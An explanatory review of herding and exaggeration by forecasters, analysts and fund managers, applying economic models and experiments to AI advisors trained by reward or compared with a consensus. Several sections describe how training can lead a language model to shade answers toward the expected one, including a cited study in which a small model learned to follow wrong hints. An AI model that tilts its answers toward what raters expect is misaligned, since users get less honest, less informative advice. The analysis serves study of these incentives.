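# Herding toward consensus in AI advisors judged against a reference answer or peer group

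## What herding is, and when comparison changes an advisor's best answer

In the economics of forecasting and advice, herding means giving an answer closer to the consensus than one's own best estimate. Exaggeration, also called contrarian reporting or anti-herding, means giving an answer further from the consensus than one's own best estimate. Economists have studied both in fund managers, stock analysts and professional forecasters. Employers and clients usually judge these advisors by comparing their forecasts with a rival's, the profession's average, or what everyone already thought.

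Developers, users and researchers now also judge AI advisors by comparison. Some training methods score several answers to one question against each other, users choose between two chatbots' replies, and researchers compare models' forecasts with market prices. Such a comparison can pull answers toward the consensus, push them away from it or have no effect, depending mostly on whether the advisor's answer can affect the standard it is judged against.

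### An example in three numbers

Suppose an advisor has to estimate next year's sales of a product. Everyone, including the client, initially expects 100. This is the shared prior and, in this example, also the consensus. The advisor then gets a private signal of 120, say from a customer survey that nobody else has seen. The survey is noisy and as precise as the prior (precision is one divided by the variance). The best estimate weights the prior and the survey by their precision. Since the weights are equal, the honest estimate is (100 + 120) / 2 = 110.

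Lowering the forecast from 120 to 110 is not herding, because a survey result 20 above expectations is probably partly luck. If the advisor met the same situation many times, sales would average 110. In *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) similarly explain that an honest forecast normally falls between what the public believes and what a forecaster's private information alone would suggest.

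An advisor who reports less than 110 is herding. A report of 105, for example, gives the survey a weight of one quarter, when the right weight is one half. Reporting 115 gives it a weight of three quarters, which is exaggeration. Each report is off by a predictable 5 on average.

### Learning and shared data

Answers also converge for reasons other than incentives. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, concede that herding is hard to define, and sort the rational explanations into three families. In the first, an action becomes more beneficial when others take it, as withdrawing money does in a bank run. In the second, managers protect their reputations. In the third, people learn from what others do. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, propose a similar classification.

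Learning from others can lead everyone to make the same choice even when nobody's incentives are distorted. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, give an example in which investors decide one after another whether to put money into a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right with some probability above one half, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. Angela, who goes first, follows her signal. Bob follows his if it agrees with Angela's choice and tosses a coin if it does not. If both invest, Claire should invest even when her own signal is bad, because her signal cancels Angela's and Bob's was more likely good than bad. Everyone after Claire is in the same position, so they all invest and their decisions reveal nothing about their private signals. Economists call this an information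 cascade. With signals that are right 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice with probability 0.434, only slightly below the 0.45 probability of error from following a single signal.

Bikhchandani and Sharma count this as herding because Claire changes her decision after watching others. But she acts on her honest estimate, and changing how she is scored or paid would not change her decision. The same thing happens in the sales example if a colleague with an independent and equally precise survey honestly forecasts 100. The advisor can infer that the colleague's survey also showed 100, so the advisor's honest estimate becomes the average of 100, 120 and 100, or about 107. An outsider who sees only the revision from 110 to 107 cannot tell whether the advisor learned something or became afraid to disagree.

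Similar answers may also come from similar data. When interest rates jump, many investors sell shares at the same time without copying each other, which Bikhchandani and Sharma call "spurious herding". Language models trained on much the same text would often agree for this reason alone.

A tight cluster of forecasts around a badly wrong number does not prove herding, although some researchers have read it as strong evidence. Marinovic and colleagues point out that honest forecasters with poor information produce the same pattern. By their formulas, if each private signal has one ninth of the precision of the prior, an honest forecaster gives it a weight of only one tenth, and the variance of the forecast errors is nine times the variance of the forecasts.

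Exchange-rate forecasts show that the choice of test can greatly change how much herding a study finds. Allayioti and Garratt's *Herding in the foreign exchange market* examined monthly forecasts for nine currencies up to 2024, typically with about 40 to 50 forecasters per currency. A test of whether individuals revise toward the current consensus indicated herding in 86% of cases, compared with 44% when the test used the previous consensus. One plausible reason is that the month's news moves both individual forecasts and the current consensus. Tests based on forecast errors tended to indicate anti-herding, and Allayioti and Garratt conclude that most differences between forecasters reflect differing views and noise.

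### Proper scoring rules

The effect of incentives is easier to isolate if we start from a score under which an advisor does best by reporting honestly. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score for probability forecasts proper if no other report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

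The Brier score is the best-known example. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If an advisor believes the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 60% gives 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22, and reporting 80% also gives 0.22. In general, the expected score is 0.21 plus the square of the report's distance from 0.7, so shading the report in either direction worsens the expected score. For a forecast of a single number, squared error also makes the advisor's true expectation the best report. In the sales example, the best report is 110, and reporting 105 or 115 adds 25 to the expected penalty.

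Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting site Metaculus applies the rule "your score is the probability you gave to what happened" to the roll of a fair die. The true chance of a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who reports 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who reports 5% scores 0.80.

### What subtracting a comparison does

Suppose the judge pays the advisor for beating someone else, and the payment is the advisor's own score minus a comparison score that the advisor's report does not influence. The report that was best before the subtraction is still best after it, because the report affects only the advisor's own score. Gneiting and Raftery state formally that a proper score remains proper when a term that depends only on the outcome is added to it.

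The rain forecast shows this with two rivals. One always reports 50%, so its Brier score is always 0.25. The other always assigns 100% to the actual outcome, so its score is always a perfect 0.

| Advisor's report | Expected Brier score | Expected lead over the rival at 50% | Expected lead over the rival who knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | +0.03 | −0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 | +0.04 | −0.21 |
| 80% | 0.22 | +0.03 | −0.22 |

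The advisor looks worse against the strong rival than against the weak one, but 70% is its best report against either.

Metaculus scores forecasters against one another. Its Peer score is a forecaster's logarithmic score, which is proper, minus the average score of the other forecasters on the same question. The Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so a forecaster can gain only if others lose, yet Metaculus still advises forecasters to "predict exactly what you believe". Forecasters can report honestly without working independently, however. The crowd's forecast is better than most individuals', so a forecaster can do decently by copying it. For that reason, Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast during the opening period of many tournament questions.

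A comparison can escape the principle in several ways:

- The judge reads the advisor's ability off the answer. What pays is then the judge's opinion, and an advisor may shade the report to look well informed.
- The judge pays only for the best answer in the field, so that the chance of coming first matters more than the average score.
- The consensus is itself the target. An advisor whose pay depends on closeness to 100 should report 100, whatever the survey showed.
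- The answer changes the comparison. If a rival sees the rain forecast and copies it, the two scores are always equal, the lead is zero whatever the advisor reports, and honesty no longer earns anything.
- The judge rescales the reward by a quantity that depends on the outcome.

Rescaling is the least obvious of these. Meteorologists often use skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the judge applies one to a single rain forecast, with a reference of 60%. The reference has a Brier score of 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. Dividing by these numbers makes the advisor's errors count more than twice as heavily on a wet day as on a dry one, so an advisor who believes 70% does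 best to exaggerate and report 84%. With a reference of 40%, the weights swap and the same advisor does best to herd toward the reference and report about 51%. Gneiting and Raftery recount that Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, provided the judge averages over them before dividing.

### Training a language model by reward

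A human advisor can read the pay scheme and respond to it, whereas a scoring rule shapes a language model's answers during training, through reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this procedure in detail. The model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible answer to a prompt. Training samples one or more answers from the policy and gives each a numerical reward. The reward may come from a check against a known solution, or from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. An update to the model's parameters then makes high-reward answers more probable, and the process repeats with new samples. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference model, usually the model from the start of this training stage.

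Most methods subtract a baseline, such as the average reward in the batch, from each answer's reward, so that an answer gains probability only if its reward is above the baseline. Lambert shows that this subtraction does not change the expected update if the baseline does not depend on the sampled answer.

Adding a constant to every reward, or subtracting one, doesn't change the average update, because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a policy gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, and both earn a reward of 1. Each time A comes up, the update raises the internal score behind A's probability by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 (times the step size). Each time B comes up, the update lowers that score by 0.8. A comes up four times as often, so the average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Subtracting a constant as a baseline does reduce noise, so updates from a small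 number of samples vary less.

One common choice, the leave-one-out baseline, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers sampled for the same prompt. Because the baseline excludes the answer's own reward, the estimate of the update stays unbiased. This works like the Peer score, with the other samples in place of the other forecasters, and it likewise requires that an answer not affect the rewards of the others.

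Herding does not require intent. The forum post *Physics of RL* distinguishes reasoning that aims at reward from behaviour that earns high reward without any thought of it, and training can strengthen either. A model may therefore learn to herd because answers near the consensus happened to score well, without ever reasoning about judges or reputations.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) formalizes this. Over one training step, the average level of any fixed property of answers, such as agreement with the user, changes by the covariance between that property and the relative change in each answer's probability. This holds even if the property is not part of the reward.

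They tested the formula on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint such as "another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Across training runs, they varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90%. They then tested the models on 512 questions where every hint was wrong. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Changing the hint had almost no effect on the answers of models whose training hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or of models trained without hints.

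A hint that is right half the time is more reliable than a guess among four options, and it may have been the best evidence available to a model that is bad at arithmetic. In that case, following the hint resembled the advisor's move from 120 to 110 and was not necessarily herding. But the model learned to follow hints in training, where most were useful, and did so just as much on questions where every hint was wrong, even though agreement was never explicitly rewarded.

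## Managers and forecasters who want to look able

Few employers pay advisors by a proper scoring rule. More often, an employer or client compares some of an advisor's answers with what happened and forms an opinion of the advisor's ability. That opinion affects the advisor's pay, promotion and repeat business. Economists call the advisor's interest in that opinion "career concerns".

### Two managers and a shared mistake

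*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) gave the classic account of how career concerns produce herding. In its model, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment. Each manager is either able or poor, and nobody, including the manager, knows which. Each receives a private signal, good or bad. An able manager's signal carries information about whether the investment will pay off, and a poor manager's signal is noise. Both managers care only about what employers will think of their ability after seeing the two decisions and the outcome.

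Able managers also tend to make the same mistakes. They look at the same evidence, so an unforeseeable event that misleads one usually misleads the others, while poor managers err independently. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sets out a simple version in which two able managers always receive the same signal.

Suppose, for example, that the investment is equally likely to succeed or fail, and each manager has a 50% chance of being able. An able manager's signal is right 80% of the time and a poor manager's 50%, so the signal of a manager of unknown ability is right 65% of the time.

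A manager who decides alone has no reason to ignore the signal, because following it gives the better chance of being right. If employers assume that the manager followed it, a correct decision raises the probability that the manager is able from 50% to 0.4/0.65, or 62%, and a wrong decision lowers it to 0.1/0.35, or 29%.

Now suppose Alice decides first and refuses to invest, which tells everyone that her signal was bad. Ben, who decides next, has a good signal. The two signals cancel, so Ben's honest estimate is that the investment has a 50% chance of success. If employers expect him to follow his own signal, they will end up with these beliefs about the chance that he is able:

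| Ben's decision | If it proves right | If it proves wrong | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest, against Alice | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| Refuse, like Alice | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The 13% comes from Bayes' rule. Since the managers disagreed, they cannot both be able, which leaves three combinations that were equally likely at the start. When the investment fails, the signals that employers infer had a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if Alice is able and Ben is poor, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if Alice is poor and Ben is able, and 0.25 if both are poor. The probability that Ben is able is therefore 0.1/0.75, or about 13%. A mistake he shares with Alice hurts his reputation far less, because the same misleading evidence could have fooled two able managers.

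Employers therefore cannot keep expecting Ben to follow his own signal. In equilibrium he copies Alice regardless of what he has seen. Employers know this, so they learn nothing about him from his decision. His reputation stays at 50%, and his information is lost.

Bob, the second investor in Bikhchandani and Sharma's cascade, also faced even odds, and he tossed a coin because he cared only about the investment. Ben strictly prefers to copy, even when he expects to lose money by doing so. Suppose a success earns 100, a failure loses 120, and Alice invests while Ben has the bad signal. At even odds, investing loses 10 on average. Ben would refuse if the money were his own, but he invests because he cares about his career.

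### Herding without correlated mistakes

If the able managers' signals were independent, agreeing with Alice would not protect Ben's reputation any more than disagreeing. His reputation would be 62% after a correct decision and 29% after a wrong one, whether or not he had copied her. If both choices were equally likely to be correct, his reputation would average 45% either way. Scharfstein and Stein concluded from this kind of tie that reputational herding requires correlated signals.

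In a 2000 comment, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that the tie depends on a special assumption, which in this example is that the starting odds are exactly even. Suppose instead that the investment starts with a 60% chance of success. Alice gets a good signal and invests. Ben gets a bad one, which cancels hers, so his estimate of the chance of success returns to 60%. Investing now gives him an expected reputation of 0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 29%, about 48%, while refusing gives him 42%. He therefore copies Alice, even though their signals are independent.

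If Alice had refused, a good signal would have brought Ben back to 60% and he would have invested anyway. In this version, managers herd only toward the choice that looked better from the start. If the line of managers is long enough, herding happens whatever the starting odds. Ottaviani and Sørensen also found herding at even odds when they allowed a third, uninformative kind of signal.

Correlated mistakes still strengthen the effect, because agreement itself then brings a reward. When the signals are independent, Ben picks the option more likely to prove right. An investor in a cascade who is using her own money would make the same choice if she stood to gain as much from a success as she would lose from a failure.

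### Why 110 becomes 105

Many advisors give a number instead of a yes or no, and they can herd without a colleague to copy. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study a single forecaster who wants to look well informed and has no special knowledge of her own talent. We can work out their result with the sales example, in which everyone expects 100, the forecaster's survey shows 120, and the honest estimate is 110.

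If the client takes every forecast to be honest, the client will infer from a forecast of 110 that the survey showed 120. When the sales figures come in, the client compares them with 120, and the closer they are, the better the survey looks and the more able the forecaster seems. But the forecaster believes that 120 is probably too high, since sales in this situation average 110. She would rather the client believed that her survey had shown 110, so she announces 105, which is what an honest forecaster would announce after a survey result of 110.

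Let *t* be the precision of the signal and *n* the precision of the prior. An honest forecaster gives the signal a weight of *t*/(*t* + *n*). A forecaster who wants to look able applies this weight twice, once to find the signal she would like to have had and once to turn that signal into the matching forecast. The weight on her actual signal is therefore (*t*/(*t* + *n*))². In the example, the weight falls from one half to one quarter.

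The shading is largest relative to the surprise in the survey when the survey and the prior are equally precise. If the survey were nine times as precise as the prior, the honest forecast would be 118 and the shaded one about 116. If the survey were perfect, or if there were no prior information, even a forecaster who cared only about her reputation would do best to forecast honestly.

### A judge who expects the shading

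The forecast of 105 misleads only a client who takes it as honest. A client who knows how the forecaster shades her forecasts will infer from 105 that the survey showed 120. To appear to have seen 110, she must now announce 102.5, and if the client expects that too, 101.25. Each round halves the weight on the survey, and the process never settles on a forecast that still reveals what the survey showed. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium exists in which the client can recover the forecaster's exact signal.

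A coarser forecast can still be honest. Suppose the forecaster says only whether her survey was above or below 100. If it was above, she expects sales to be above 100 too, and her reputation benefits more if the client places her in the "above" group. For the same reason, she reports "below" if it was below. She has no reason to lie, and the client has no finer information to exploit.

With a standard deviation of 20 for both the prior and the survey error, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula translates the two messages into forecasts of about 111 and 89. A forecaster whose survey showed 101 and one whose survey showed 150 both announce 111. Sales after such an announcement do average 111, so the forecast has no bias toward the consensus. It has lost detail. The cost appears in the client's average squared error under the same assumptions:

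| What the client relies on | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The prior of 100 alone | 400 |
| The coarse forecast, 111 or 89 | 273 |
| The shaded forecast, believed as it stands | 250 |
| The honest forecast | 200 |

In this example, a client who recognizes the shading gets worse forecasts than one who takes the forecasts at face value. There is always an even worse equilibrium, in which the forecasts carry no information and the client ignores them.

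*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that full honesty breaks down for almost any combination of prior beliefs and career payoffs when signals vary continuously, not only when they follow a bell curve. One exception is an expert whose signal is either exactly right or pure noise. She does best to report it, because any other answer is almost certain to be wrong. Honesty is also possible with yes-or-no signals, like Alice's, as long as the starting odds are not too lopsided.

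Ottaviani and Sørensen still expect forecasts biased toward the consensus in practice if clients are not fully rational, or if forecasters care about accuracy as well as reputation. But the usual statistical test, which looks for a correlation between forecasts and their errors, would not detect coarse forecasts, because their errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts. To detect the loss of information directly, a researcher would need to know what the forecaster privately knew.

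### Scoring the announced error

The problem disappears if the client commits in advance to judging the forecaster by how far her announced number is from actual sales. The client then compares sales with the announced 110, not with the 120 that led to it. The forecaster expects sales of 110, so she announces 110.

A commitment to judge a forecaster only by her error is hard to keep. Once the results are in, a client learns more about her ability by working out her signal than by looking at her error alone, because a forecaster who always repeats the prior may have respectable errors and no talent. A single employer can write a scoring formula into a contract, but the many employers in a labour market can't promise to ignore what they have learned.

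The forecaster also goes back to forecasting honestly if the client mistakes the forecast for the raw survey result. A forecast of 110 then makes the client think the survey showed 110, which is what the forecaster wants.

### Advisors who know how good they are

In the cases so far, the advisor knows no more about her own ability than the judge does. An experienced advisor may know much more, and this can lead her to exaggerate her differences from the consensus instead of herding toward it.

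Able forecasters have better information, so their honest estimates are further from the prior. Suppose the prior is 100 and two forecasters both have surveys showing 120. One knows that her survey is three times as precise as the prior, so her honest estimate is 115. The other knows that his is only a third as precise, so his is 105. A client who can't see the quality of the surveys will tend to take a forecast far from the prior as a sign of an able forecaster. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that with normally distributed signals, a forecaster whom the client believes to be reporting her honest estimate gains by moving further from the prior, even though the client later sees the outcome. If the client instead expects her to report the raw signal, she still has an incentive to move toward the prior, though this incentive is weaker for abler forecasters.

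Suppose experts face a yes-or-no question where "yes" starts with a probability of 80%. Able experts get a correct signal 90% of the time, and poor experts 60%. After a signal for "no", an able expert gives "no" a probability of 69%, while a poor expert gives it only 27%. If everyone reported the answer they thought more likely, only able experts would ever say "no". Saying it would therefore prove ability, so poor experts would want to say it too.

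In the most informative equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe for this case, able experts with a signal for "no" always say "no", and poor experts with the same signal sometimes do. Both behave this way even when the prior for "yes" is so strong that nobody should believe "no". If the prior probability of "yes" is 95%, an able expert who gets a signal for "no" still thinks "yes" is 68% likely, but says "no".

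Trueman (1994) first analyzed experts who know their own ability, and Avery and Chevalier (1999) and Levy (2004), among others, extended the analysis. Avery and Chevalier suggest that young managers, who know little about their own ability, should be cautious, and that older ones should exaggerate. Consistent with this, Lamont (2002) found that older forecasters stray further from the consensus. Prendergast and Stole (1996) predict the opposite, with young managers exaggerating and older ones being cautious, when a manager makes repeated decisions about the same unchanging question and the judges never learn the answer. The predictions differ because the judges see different things, so age alone is a poor test of whether career concerns affect behavior.

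### When the judge compares reputations

An employer may care less about how good an advisor is than about whether she is better than the alternatives. Zwiebel's *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (1995) describes how such comparisons can keep managers close to the herd. Managers who use an industry's standard technology share much of the same luck, so an employer can filter it out by comparing them. If a manager adopts a better but unusual technology, the employer has to judge her on noisier results. A manager of middling ability who fears dismissal may therefore stay with the standard technology. Very good managers are unlikely to be dismissed even if their results are noisier, and very poor ones may prefer noisier results because they improve their chances of keeping their jobs.

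Comparison alone does not have this effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider several experts who receive independent signals, report at the same time, and may be rewarded less when their rivals are more able. Each expert behaves just as she would if only her own reputation counted, because the judge can learn nothing about the others' ability from her report. The earlier result on subtracting a rival's score is similar.

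The result assumes that rewards depend on the experts' actual abilities, averaged over the judge's beliefs about them. It does not cover a judge who gives the entire reward to the expert with the best reputation. Prizes for the single most accurate forecast are a different case, and in Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model they push forecasters away from the consensus.

### A test with coloured balls

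Outside a laboratory, researchers rarely know what an advisor privately knew. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, avoided this problem with an experiment in which 94 people played reporters or evaluators. A computer picked an informative or an uninformative urn with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Every ball had a shell and a hidden core, each blue or orange. The shell always matched the core in the informative urn, but its colour gave no information about the core in the uninformative one.

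The reporter saw the shell and sent a report of its colour to the evaluator. The evaluator then saw the core as well, and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher, and evaluators earned more when it was accurate. The estimate represented the reporter's reputation for being well informed.

Blue cores were always more common, and reporters could misreport only by calling an orange shell blue. Before seeing the shell, they chose either to report its colour truthfully or to say blue whatever it was. The experiment could therefore show herding toward the more likely colour but not exaggeration away from it.

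The experimenters varied how predictable the core's color was. When six of every ten balls had blue cores, an orange shell meant a 67% chance of an orange core. A trusting evaluator would then reward the truth, and honest reporting was one of several equilibria. When eight of every ten had blue cores, an orange shell meant only a 43% chance of an orange core. A reporter who saw an orange shell was then more likely to be right by saying blue, and no honest equilibrium existed.

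Each session ran for 64 rounds, with new pairs in every round. Among experienced players, reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time when six in ten cores were blue and 37% of the time when eight in ten were. The difference was statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts. But about half the plans were dishonest even in the six-in-ten condition, where honesty could have been an equilibrium. Given how the evaluators actually behaved, the truthful plan was slightly better in that condition.

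The averages combine several types of reporter. About 41% misreported most of the time in both conditions, and 30% were mostly truthful in both, perhaps because they disliked lying. Only 15% switched between honesty and misreporting as the theory prescribes.

Evaluators also misjudged how often reporters told the truth. Their estimated median belief that a reporter was truthful was 50% in the six-in-ten condition and 65% in the eight-in-ten condition. Reporters were in fact truthful less often in the eight-in-ten condition. When a report of blue proved wrong in that condition, evaluators put the chance that the urn was informative at 30% on average. It should have been 44%, given how often reporters actually misreported.

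To separate the reporters' reasoning from the evaluators' mistakes, Meloso and colleagues had 47 other people report to a computer that treated every report as truthful. The share of truthful plans rose by 17 percentage points, to roughly two thirds, in the six-in-ten condition, but hardly changed in the eight-in-ten condition, where misreporting was rewarded. Another 48 people reported to a computer that started out neutral and learned from experience whether to trust reporters. They behaved much like the people who had reported to human evaluators. So honest reporting required both real uncertainty about the answer and an evaluator who reliably trusted the report, and that trust was easily lost.

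### Eminent experts and safe advice

Two models from 2025 are about a different choice, whether to recommend a safe option or a risky one. Conservatism here means preferring the safe option, which counts as herding only if the safe option is also what everyone expects.

In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), an outcome becomes visible only when a client follows risky advice, so safe advice leaves the expert's reputation unchanged. The expert recommends the risky option if her confidence in it exceeds a threshold, equal to the loss from a visible failure divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a visible success. If a success adds 10 to the value of her career and a failure subtracts 15, the threshold is 60%. If she becomes eminent, so that a success adds only 5 and a failure subtracts 20, the threshold rises to 80%.

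Eminent experts would then recommend risks less often and succeed more often when they do. This result assumes that failures become more damaging, relative to the benefit of successes, as reputation rises. Lukyanov and Vlasova acknowledge that the pattern can reverse if successes become more informative instead. They also note that clients are more likely to follow an eminent expert's risky advice, but this doesn't affect the expert's threshold for recommending a risk. A bonus for success does lower the threshold, and a bonus of 15 would lower the eminent expert's from 80% to 50%.

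In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) attribute advisers' excessive caution to the way employers update their beliefs, and look for the cheapest way to correct it. In their model, nobody knows the adviser's ability in advance, and the adviser would choose the right projects if reputation did not matter. They find that the employer should pay after failure rather than after success. Suppose the employer wants advisers to recommend any project with at least a 60% chance of success, and that recommended projects succeed 80% of the time on average. An adviser at the threshold needs an extra expected payment of 1 to recommend the project. A success bonus would have to be 1/0.6, and the employer would pay it on 80% of recommendations, for an average cost of 1.33 per recommendation. A payment after failure would have to be 1/0.4, but the employer would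 pay it on only 20% of recommendations, for an average cost of 0.50.

The employer does best to correct advisers' caution only partly or not at all, because the last few marginal projects are worth less than the payments needed to get advisers to recommend them. The case for paying advisers to be less cautious also depends on their not knowing their own ability. Lukyanov and colleagues cite 2015 work by Chen in which advisers who know their ability can recommend too much risk.

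### What a language model would need

All these models require a judge who forms an opinion of the advisor's ability and an advisor whose answers respond to that opinion. A language model's answers would come to respond to it through training.

Many rewards don't depend on this kind of opinion. A program that checks an answer against a known solution scores the announced answer without inferring what evidence the model had, much like the client who commits to judging announced errors. A person or reward model that rates how knowledgeable an answer seems is closer to the evaluators in the experiment, and may give the rating without access to the correct answer.

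In the eight-in-ten condition, eight in ten shells in the informative urn were blue, compared with five in ten in the uninformative urn. Suppose an evaluator trusts the reporter but never sees the core. A report of blue raises the probability of the informative urn to 8/13, or 62%, and a report of orange lowers it to 2/7, or 29%. The reporter therefore does better by reporting blue, whatever they have seen. Similarly, a rater who judges a model's competence without ever learning the correct answer would reward it for giving the expected one.

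The opinion must also affect the model's parameters, or at least which version of the model a developer keeps. Users may lose trust in a chatbot after a series of mistakes, but if nobody retrains or replaces it, its answers will not change in response. The model must also have some information that points away from the expected answer, since otherwise there is no differing answer to shift toward the expected one.

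Whether training pushes a model toward the consensus or away from it would depend partly on whether the model can tell when it is likely to be right. If its internal state contains no information about this, it resembles a forecaster who does not know her own talent and gains by staying near the consensus. If training can make its answers depend on how reliable it is on a given question, it is closer to an expert who knows her ability, and a judge that rewards bold answers could teach it to exaggerate.

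## Stock analysts and the consensus earnings forecast

"Sell-side" analysts work for brokerage firms and investment banks, where they follow a group of listed companies and publish research for investors. They forecast each company's earnings per share for the coming quarters and years, and usually recommend buying, holding or selling the stock. Analysts are a good profession in which to look for herding because several often cover the same company, databases store their dated forecasts, and the company later reports what it actually earned.

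The consensus is an average of the forecasts outstanding at a given time. Researchers compute it in different ways. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, count only forecasts issued at least a day before the one they are testing, and weight each by one divided by its age in days. If three other analysts forecast $2.10 one day ago, $2.00 two days ago and $1.90 four days ago, the simple average is $2.00 and the weighted consensus is about $2.04.

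### What analysts gain and lose by their forecasts

Accuracy matters to an analyst's career. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik) found that relatively accurate forecasters were more likely to move up to a high-status brokerage house. *Measuring the Career Concerns of Security Analysts* (Kubik and Hong, 2000) found that high-status houses were more likely than others to dismiss an analyst for poor forecasts. Poor forecasters who kept their jobs were more likely to lose coverage of large or widely followed companies.

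But analysts' employers also earn trading commissions and underwriting fees. Chen and Jiang cite press reports that brokers often tie analysts' pay to the commissions they generate, and a forecast far from the consensus tends to generate more trading. An analyst may also want to please a company's managers, who can give underwriting business to the analyst's employer and information to the analyst. Hong and Kubik found that, at equal accuracy, analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus had better career outcomes. For stocks the analyst's employer had underwritten, job moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism.

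### Inexperienced analysts stay closer

In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) tested whether analysts herd more when they have more reason to worry about their careers, as the reputational models predict. They compared analysts by experience, because newcomers have short track records and most of their careers ahead of them. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts and, at equal accuracy, for bold forecasts (those far from the consensus).

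Inexperienced analysts accordingly deviated less from the consensus, were less likely to forecast early, and revised their forecasts more often. Forecasting late helps an analyst stay close to the consensus, but it also lets them learn from colleagues, so it doesn't show on its own that anyone is hiding an opinion.

The dismissals are stronger evidence about incentives. An employer who cared only about errors would have no reason to punish analysts for bold forecasts that were as accurate as their peers'. However, some of the penalty may have been for pessimism, since a bold forecast can be above or below the consensus and Hong and Kubik found that employers reward optimism.

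Fund managers show a similar pattern. Chevalier and Ellison's *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* found, using data from 1992 to 1994, that dismissal depended more on performance for younger managers than for older ones. Younger managers also held more conventional portfolios and took less risk specific to individual investments.

Using data from a *Business Week* survey, Lamont found in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* that economic forecasters grew bolder with age, which made them significantly less accurate. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got contradictory results, which the paper relates to a difference in method between the surveys. *Business Week* printed the forecasters' names, while the Philadelphia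 survey keeps individual forecasts anonymous, so a striking forecast there brings no publicity.

### Bold forecasts can be better or worse

Lamont's radical forecasters were less accurate, but Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts' bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. They call a revised forecast bold if it is above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both. Other revisions count as herding. If an analyst previously forecast $2.00 and the consensus is $2.20, a revision to $2.10 is herding, while $2.30 and $1.90 are both bold.

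Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage, and less likely if they followed many industries. The traits associated with boldness are mostly signs of better information or more resources. So the accuracy of bold forecasts doesn't mean a poorly informed analyst would do better by being bolder. An analyst who moves from $2.00 to $2.10 may simply have learned something from the consensus.

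An analyst's distance from the consensus depends on how much the analyst knows and how they use that knowledge. Chen and Jiang show this with a formula, which we can apply to the earlier pair of forecasters. Both got 120 from their surveys, but the first survey was three times as precise as the prior and the second was one third as precise, so their honest estimates were 115 and 105.

If the better-informed analyst herds slightly and reports 113, while the other exaggerates slightly and reports 106, the one who herds is still much further from the consensus. If the prior has a standard deviation of 20 and both analysts keep weighting their surveys this way across many forecasts, the typical distance from the consensus is about 15 for the analyst who herds and 12 for the one who exaggerates.

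The same problem affects comparisons between easy and difficult forecasts. Marinovic and colleagues cite studies in which analysts herd more when uncertainty is greater or the result is further away. If analysts' private information is worse in those conditions, their honest forecasts would also be closer to the consensus.

### Checking a forecast against its error

A better test compares forecasts with the earnings later reported. If an analyst makes the best use of the available information, nothing the analyst knew at the time should predict the forecast error. In particular, forecasts above the consensus should be neither too high nor too low on average.

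Chen and Jiang measure the error as the forecast minus actual earnings, and fit a line relating it to the forecast's distance from the consensus. The slope is

1 − (right weight on private information) / (actual weight on private information).

A slope of zero means the analyst used the right weight. A negative slope indicates herding and a positive slope exaggeration. In the sales example, a survey result of 120 deserves a weight of one half, and sales after such a result average 110:

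| Forecaster | Forecast | Distance from consensus | Average error | Slope | Chance that the forecast is too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | 105 | +5 | −5 | −1 | 36% |
| Honest | 110 | +10 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
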